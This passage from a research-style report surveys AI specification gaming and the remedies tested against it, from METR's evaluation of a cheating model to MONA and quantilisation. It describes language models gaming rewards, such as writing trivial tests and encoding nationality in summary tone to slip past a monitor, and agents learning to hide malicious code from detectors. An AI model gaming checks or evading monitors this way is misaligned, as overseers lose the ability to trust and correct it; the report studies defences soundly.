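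METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. This reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there, which makes the first explanation easier to believe. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of this practice.

### Missing base rates and uncertain causes

None of these cases shows what share of deployed systems game their specifications. Thompson and colleagues tested three cars, two of which turned out to contain the software, but this is no basis for estimating the share of all diesel cars that did. METR knows how many attempts it made, but its tasks have automatic scorers and customers' requests often don't, so the chances to game and the chances of being caught both differ from those in ordinary use. METR also believes that the instructions in its agent software and the exact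 wording of its tasks can influence the cheating rate, which fits the large effects of wording in ImpossibleBench.

The three investigations differ most in how firmly they established a cause. The Ariane Inquiry Board recovered both inertial units, read their memories, examined the code and reproduced the failure in simulation. It describes the technical causes as established "beyond reasonable doubt". After road tests raised questions about Volkswagen's cars, regulators could demand an answer from the company and refuse to certify its cars. Volkswagen made its admission sixteen months after the road-test report.

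Reading a language model's code does not explain why it cheats, because no line contains that decision, and no law comparable to the Clean Air Act gave METR the power to demand an explanation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post about the evaluation. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says that it changed no conclusions as a result. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

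METR's access has improved. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that for a study published that spring it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how these companies used them. METR could read the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither kind of access shows which behaviour the training rewarded.

The high rate of cheating therefore still has several possible explanations. Faulty training tasks may have rewarded exploits, which is the closest parallel to Feldt's simulator. The model may be better at finding weaknesses that earlier models would also have used if they had found them. METR's prompts may have made a high score sound more important than the rules, or METR may have become better at spotting cheats. A developer could test the first explanation by repairing the training tasks, repeating part of the training and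 comparing the two models. An outside evaluator with access only to the finished model could not do this, but could test the effect of the prompts.

After the Hugging Face incident, The Decoder reports, METR called for independent investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement-learning runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

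## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they work

A repair can change the evaluator, the simulator behind it, the reward or the optimiser, but it helps only if it fixes the part that is at fault. Feldt's simulator computed the force wrongly, so a better penalty formula would not have helped. Sims's creatures scored well by falling over, and they could still have done so in a flawless simulator.

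### Scoring code that rejects impossible values

Scoring code that only penalises values above a limit lets through both NaN and forces that have wrapped round to negative numbers. Safer code accepts a landing only if every value is physically possible, and gives everything else the worst penalty. For the aircraft score it could look like this:

```
function landing_penalty(log, mass, start_speed):
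    WORST = 4000
    if any step is missing from log: return WORST

    for each force, speed and position in log:
        if not (lowest_possible <= value <= highest_possible):
            return WORST

    energy_lost = ½ × mass × (start_speed² − final_speed²)
    work_done   = sum over all steps of force × distance covered
    if not (|work_done − energy_lost| <= 0.02 × energy_lost):
        return WORST

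    return overrun + cable + retardation + hook penalties
```

The wording "if not" makes the code reject NaN. A real force slightly above the cable's limit is still within the possible range, so it gets the ordinary penalty.

The range test alone misses about one overflowing force in 12,000, because the force wraps round to an acceptable value between 0 and 360,000 N. A long search could find programs that produce such a force.

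The energy balance closes this gap by comparing the recorded force with the aircraft's motion. Stopping the 20,000 kg aircraft from 80 m/s removes 64 million joules. If the aircraft stops within 5 m and the log shows no force above 360,000 N, the recorded work is at most 1.8 million joules, far less than the energy removed, so the landing gets the worst penalty. A program that never brakes passes the balance because it removes no energy and records no force, but it gets the overrun penalty.

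The energy balance could also reveal the jolt from the invented airfield, which broke the landing gear between two readings, because the aircraft would lose energy that no recorded force explains. With a tolerance of 2% of 64 million joules, the check could miss a loss of up to 1.28 million joules, equivalent to an extra 256,000 N over one 5 m step. The tolerance cannot go much below 1% because the simplest method of calculating the motion step by step is off by about 0.8% in this landing. Early in the landing, applying the 2% tolerance to each step separately would let only about 4,000 N of extra force go undetected.

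This code is an illustration and has not been tested on Feldt's simulator. It would take almost no compute to run, and writing it requires knowing the physics but not the particular bug. It cannot supply a missing criterion such as the centre line, and many tasks have no conserved quantity like energy. For coding agents, the nearest equivalent is a second set of tests that the agent cannot see, like the hidden tests Zhao and colleagues used in 2026 to expose large gaps.

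### Searching for faults on purpose

Lehman and colleagues use the term "unintended debugging" for cases in which evolution reveals and exploits an unknown bug. Engineers can search for such bugs deliberately before they train a controller. For the aircraft, they could run the usual search but with a score that rewards programs for combining a low landing penalty with a large energy mismatch. Any program that scores well is an exploit, and engineers can use it to locate the bug.

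Such a search needs a second way to recognise a bad result. In Feldt's WiseR prototype, the developer judges the results, and those judgements also guide the next round of search. Feldt reports a single case study and gives no detection rate.

Finding no faults is weak reassurance unless the search is large. If 200,000 independent random candidates trigger no fault, any fault probably affects fewer than 1.5 candidates in 100,000, because a search of that size would miss a more common one less than 5% of the time. A fault of that frequency could still occur 240 times in a training programme with 16 million candidates. The search for faults therefore has to be about as intensive as the training it is meant to protect.

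### Noise and varied physics

Robot controllers evolved in simulation often rely on details that the simulator gets wrong. Jakobi (1997) addressed this by modelling only the few features that the task needs and varying everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of these varied details then scores well in some trials and badly in others. He also varied the modelled features slightly so that controllers would tolerate small errors in them. Controllers evolved in these crude simulations worked on real robots. Engineers later applied a similar idea, called domain randomisation, to neural networks, varying properties such as friction, mass, lighting and surface texture.

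Whether the variation blocks an exploit depends on how often the exploit still works. Suppose the intended gait scores 30, and an exploit scores 100 when it works and 0 when it fails. Selection on the average score favours the intended gait only if the variation makes the exploit fail in more than 70% of trials.

Varying the physics of the aircraft simulator would not have stopped programs from exploiting an integer overflow. If a program demanded a braking force of 3 billion newtons and the strength of the brakes varied by 20% either way, the force would lie between 2.4 and 3.6 billion newtons. Every value in that range wraps round to a negative number, so the program would pass every time.

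Varying the test conditions works much better once the scoring code rejects negative forces. The program then has to produce a force within a range 360,000 N wide. A 20% change in the brakes moves the force by hundreds of millions of newtons, so the program would have to hit that range by luck in all 25 test landings.

Noise also fails against errors that are always in the same direction. Sims's swimmers gained energy from Euler's method in proportion to the square of the time step. If the time step varied randomly and uniformly between half and one and a half times its normal size, the average gain would rise by about 8%, because the longer steps would raise the gain more than the shorter ones would reduce it.

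Varied trials take more computation, and a controller that must cope with every variation may be more cautious than the real machine requires. Designers need to know which parts of the simulator are unreliable, but they don't need to know how a controller might exploit them. The robot experiments measured whether controllers worked in the real world, which is related to, but not the same as, how often they gamed the simulator.

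### Shaping that makes circling worthless

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal and did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 m away, and the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer and loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 60 m across earns 60 points per lap, so 17 laps earn more than reaching the goal.

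Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to give such hints safely. The designer assigns each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), which says how promising the state is. For a step from *s* to *s*′ the extra reward is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that training gives to a reward one step later. Adding up these rewards over a ride, with each step discounted, gives

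[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential between the start and the end cancels. If the ride never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(*s*_T) shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting point, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best.

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, γ be 0.99, and one step cover half a lap. The table gives the discounted total after two steps.

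| Two steps | Reward for approach only | Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), without γ | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 | 19.9 |
| One full circle | 60 | 0.6 | 19.9 |
| 120 m straight towards the goal | 119.4 | 119.4 | 137.5 |

With the potential-based reward, riding in a circle earns exactly as much extra reward as waiting. Without the discount factor γ in the formula, each lap would give a small net gain, because the penalty for riding away comes later and counts slightly less. Over an unlimited time, waiting, circling and riding to the goal all collect the same 1,000 points of extra reward, so the original reward for arriving determines which behaviour is best. The direct ride collects the points sooner, which speeds up learning.

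Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward of another form can change the best policy in some environment, so designers who know nothing about the environment have no other safe choice. Time limits can cause a problem in practice because, if training stops halfway, the last potential remains in the sum unless the designer sets it to zero.

This remedy takes almost no effort and requires no list of possible exploits, but it protects only against faults in the hints. If the best policy under the original reward is to make a force overflow or put a bucket over the program's head, it remains the best policy after the hints are added. The driving papers that Knox and colleagues audited show that designers may also not use the method at all.

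### Choosing at random among good candidates

An optimiser usually returns the candidate with the highest score, which is also the most likely to have benefited from a fault in the scoring. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation as an alternative. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger with a system that is told to win money on the stock market and has no incentive to avoid causing a crash.

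A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as demonstrations by people, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states that it picks any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. This guarantees that if hidden harm averages *k* under the base distribution, it averages at most *k*/*q* under the quantiliser.

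For the evaluator fault that one random program in 100,000 triggers, a search of 200,000 independent programs has an 86% chance of finding an exploit and will then return it or one just like it. A quantiliser with *q* = 1% has at most a 0.1% chance of picking an exploit. If scores follow a bell curve, the quantiliser's average score is lower, at about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4.5 for the best of 200,000.

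Drawing 100 random programs and keeping the best carries the same 0.1% risk of selecting an exploit as quantilisation does. Quantilisation is therefore close to searching less, much like early stopping, and has the same drawback of being as unlikely to select a rare excellent program as a rare exploit.

The guarantee applies when the unmeasured part of the objective has an upper limit, and is most useful when that part can only lower the score. Carey proves that if the unmeasured part could be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

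Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks, giving each learner a misleading score:

| Task | Proxy | What the optimiser learned |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Distance to the right | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | To lean over and fall |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | To trap the ball between two bumpers |

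Quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than the optimisers in all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, at *q* = 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Theory would have predicted the best result in Pinball, the one task in which the hidden part of the reward could only lower the total.

A shortage of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of some 3,800 Hopper demonstrations is about 38 examples, but pinball had only 380 demonstrations, so its top 1% is about four. Carey's quantilisers were neural networks trained to imitate the selected examples, and a network trained on only four games will imitate them badly. The results support quantilisation as protection against gaming, but they give designers little reason to prefer it to imitation when good demonstrations are scarce.

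### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design changes how a robot uses the formula it receives. Instead of maximising the formula, the robot asks which true objectives would have led a reasonably competent designer to write it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training),

where β represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability for each possible true reward.

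In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains no lava, and her reward formula has no term for it. The robot would behave the same way on that map whether or not the true reward penalised lava, so the formula is no evidence either way. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, though it is fairly certain about grass.

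Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, the direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, and the detour takes ten steps. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance that lava is harmless and a 10% chance that each square of it adds a further penalty of 10.

| Route | Lava harmless | Lava harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6 | −26 | −8 |
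| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to bad possibilities, so the robot takes the detour.

The inference requires a lot of computation, because comparing the written formula with the alternatives means solving a planning problem for each one to work out how a robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of alternatives. The other treats the behaviour that the formula produces in training as a set of expert demonstrations, with a larger set for a more skilled designer.

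Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld called Lavaland. In one variation, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that followed the designer's reward formula literally went to those squares, while a robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In the harder variations, the designer had built no lava detector, and the robot had to recognize from raw observations that the terrain was unfamiliar. The researchers report that their approach substantially outperformed following the formula literally.

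Designers need a set of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one, but they don't need to foresee hazards such as lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, can use any set of possible rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid harmless things, such as a new bridge.

The method is weakest when the formula fails in the training environment itself, because it assumes that behaviour there is roughly what the designer wanted. Applied to the aircraft simulator, it would treat enormous braking forces as evidence about what Feldt wanted. It would also treat a boat's circling for points in training as evidence that the designers wanted it to circle.

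### Staying near a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show how far a learned policy can move from an acceptable reference policy before its score becomes unreliable.

They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and measure the change with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = (average of *new frequency / reference frequency* under the new policy) − 1.

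If the proxy and the true reward have correlation *r* under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the learned policy gains 2 on the proxy. With χ² = 6.25, the true gain is at least (2 − 0.6 × 2.5)/0.8, or about 0.6. With χ² = 25, the formula gives −1.25, and the true reward may have fallen. Training on the proxy minus a multiple of √χ² therefore rewards a high score only if it doesn't require behaviour too far from the reference.

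Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, but they usually apply KL divergence to the choice of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues use a different divergence and apply it to visits to states, because small changes in action can add up. A controller that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes acts much like the reference controller at each step, but it can take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

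The reason for using χ² rather than KL divergence is that it more strongly penalizes actions the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose the reference policy takes an action one time in a million, and the learned policy takes it 1% of the time, or 10,000 times as often. This adds about 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to χ², but only about 0.01 × ln 10,000 = 0.09 to the KL divergence. The penalty would be infinite for a braking force of billions of newtons, which a sensible reference controller would never command.

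No simple formula gives the visit frequencies in a large simulator. The training method, ORPO, therefore trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and uses its output to estimate the ratio of their visit frequencies. ORPO alternates between training this network and training the controller.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used, in the tomato gridworld, and on a language model. In the glucose simulator they swapped the objectives, so that the patient's health was the true reward and the cost of insulin dominated the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher values are better.

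| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

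In every environment, training on the proxy alone made the true reward much worse than the reference, and adding the χ² penalty made it better. In traffic and glucose, the method achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, perhaps because good policies there differ greatly from the reference. A variant that counted only states, not actions, did somewhat better, at −10.68.

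The language-model result is less impressive than it looks. For chatbots of this kind, counting visits and counting actions are equivalent, so only the choice of χ² matters. In a separate comparison, another model rated the χ²-trained model's answers above the reference model's 52.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for KL was 51.5%, but one of its five runs fell to 12%, so the main advantage of χ² was reliability. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

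A bigger problem is that the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, which was chosen using the true reward. Designers who lack the true reward cannot do this. In the traffic test, using a quarter of the best strength lowered the result from −1.15 to about −54, close to the result with no protection.

In theory, this problem can be avoided by setting the penalty strength to the standard deviation of the proxy, which is always cautious enough. At that setting, the true reward was better than the reference policy's in traffic (−1.85) and tomatoes (7.99) and about equal in the pandemic simulator (−12.20). It was slightly worse for the language model (16.13) and much worse for glucose (−113.3). The reference policy itself was an available solution, so the lower reward for glucose presumably comes from approximations in training. The proof does not cover those approximations, so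 a designer would still have to test the finished controller.

### Training one step at a time

Some exploits need preparation. A program first disables a sensor, at no immediate gain, and collects the reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because it passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that link. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

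immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

The clearest test is a gridworld, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The program should push one box into the hole. A camera covers the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The program earns 1 point for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A hidden score gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box.

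If the program delivers one box in six steps without blocking the camera, it earns 0.94 on both scores. It can instead push one box in front of the camera, deliver the other box unseen and then deliver the first box. If this takes 15 steps, the program earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 on the observed score and −0.15 on the hidden one.

Ordinary training credits the push that blocks the camera with the later reward, whereas MONA credits it only with the loss of 0.01 and the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer who knows how valuable each position is to a program that does the task properly. A push towards the hole that leaves three steps to go leads to a position worth 0.97, while a push towards the camera that leaves eight leads to one worth 0.92. MONA therefore trains the agent to push towards the hole, although nobody told the overseer that cameras can be blocked.

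The margin in this example is only 0.05, so errors in the overseer's estimates matter. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, programs trained on single steps often failed to deliver a box. Training over a slightly longer horizon, with rewards passed back a few steps, restored performance, but when the horizon was too long, the programs blocked the camera again. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon that gave good performance without the exploit, which they could do because they had the hidden score.

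In tests that varied how many boxes it took to block the camera, the horizon could safely be longer when the exploit needed more steps. A designer who doesn't know the exploit would have to guess how many steps it takes.

Neural networks gave the same result. Over ten trials, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while MONA converged on making a single delivery. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA with a network that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new network learned the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes the incentives, since a method that only kept programs from discovering the exploit could not have removed it.

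Two further tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it would write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

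In the other test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, so the best honest score was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this because the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and the monitor that read the summaries almost never objected. With MONA, the score stayed at about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

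MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a separate, fixed model, the tone of the summaries again encoded nationality. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. Demanding an enormous braking force once is also a single-step exploit.

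MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding Move 37. In January 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to keep MONA for more capable ones. That advice predates the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the published tests of MONA do not include agents of that kind.

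### Costs, and what designers must know beforehand

None of these methods requires designers to predict the exact exploit, but each requires something else.

| Remedy | Main cost | What designers need | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and energy checks | A few lines of code | Possible ranges and a physical law | Missing criteria |
| Search for evaluator faults | As much computation as training | A second way to recognise bad results | Faults that both measures share |
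| Varied physics | More trials, more cautious controllers | A list of unreliable features | Exploits that survive the variation |
| Potential-based shaping | Very little | A rough measure of progress | Faults in the original reward |
| Quantilisation | Lower scores | Many demonstrations, few of them harmful | Harm common in the demonstrations |
| Inverse reward design | Heavy computation, avoidance of harmless novelty | Possible true rewards | Formulas that already fail in training |
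| χ² penalty | A second network, tuning | An acceptable reference policy | Harm that the reference also does |
| MONA | Loss of good plans nobody foresees | An overseer who can judge single steps | Single-step exploits |

The most common remedy in practice is to patch the specification, which requires knowing the exploit. Krcah changed his height measure only after seeing that it rewarded towers, and his new measure rewarded somersaults. Sanity checks on a reward function require less knowledge, because designers can test whether the function scores a parked car above a crash before any controller has learned to crash.

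Training an agent against a detector can make its exploits harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that earns money by sending malicious code and a monitor that scans outgoing files for it. If the agent loses reward whenever the monitor flags a file, it may learn to compress the code so that the monitor can't detect it. They compare this to weak antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping at least one detector out of training, but then loses the quick improvement in measured behaviour that training against it would bring.
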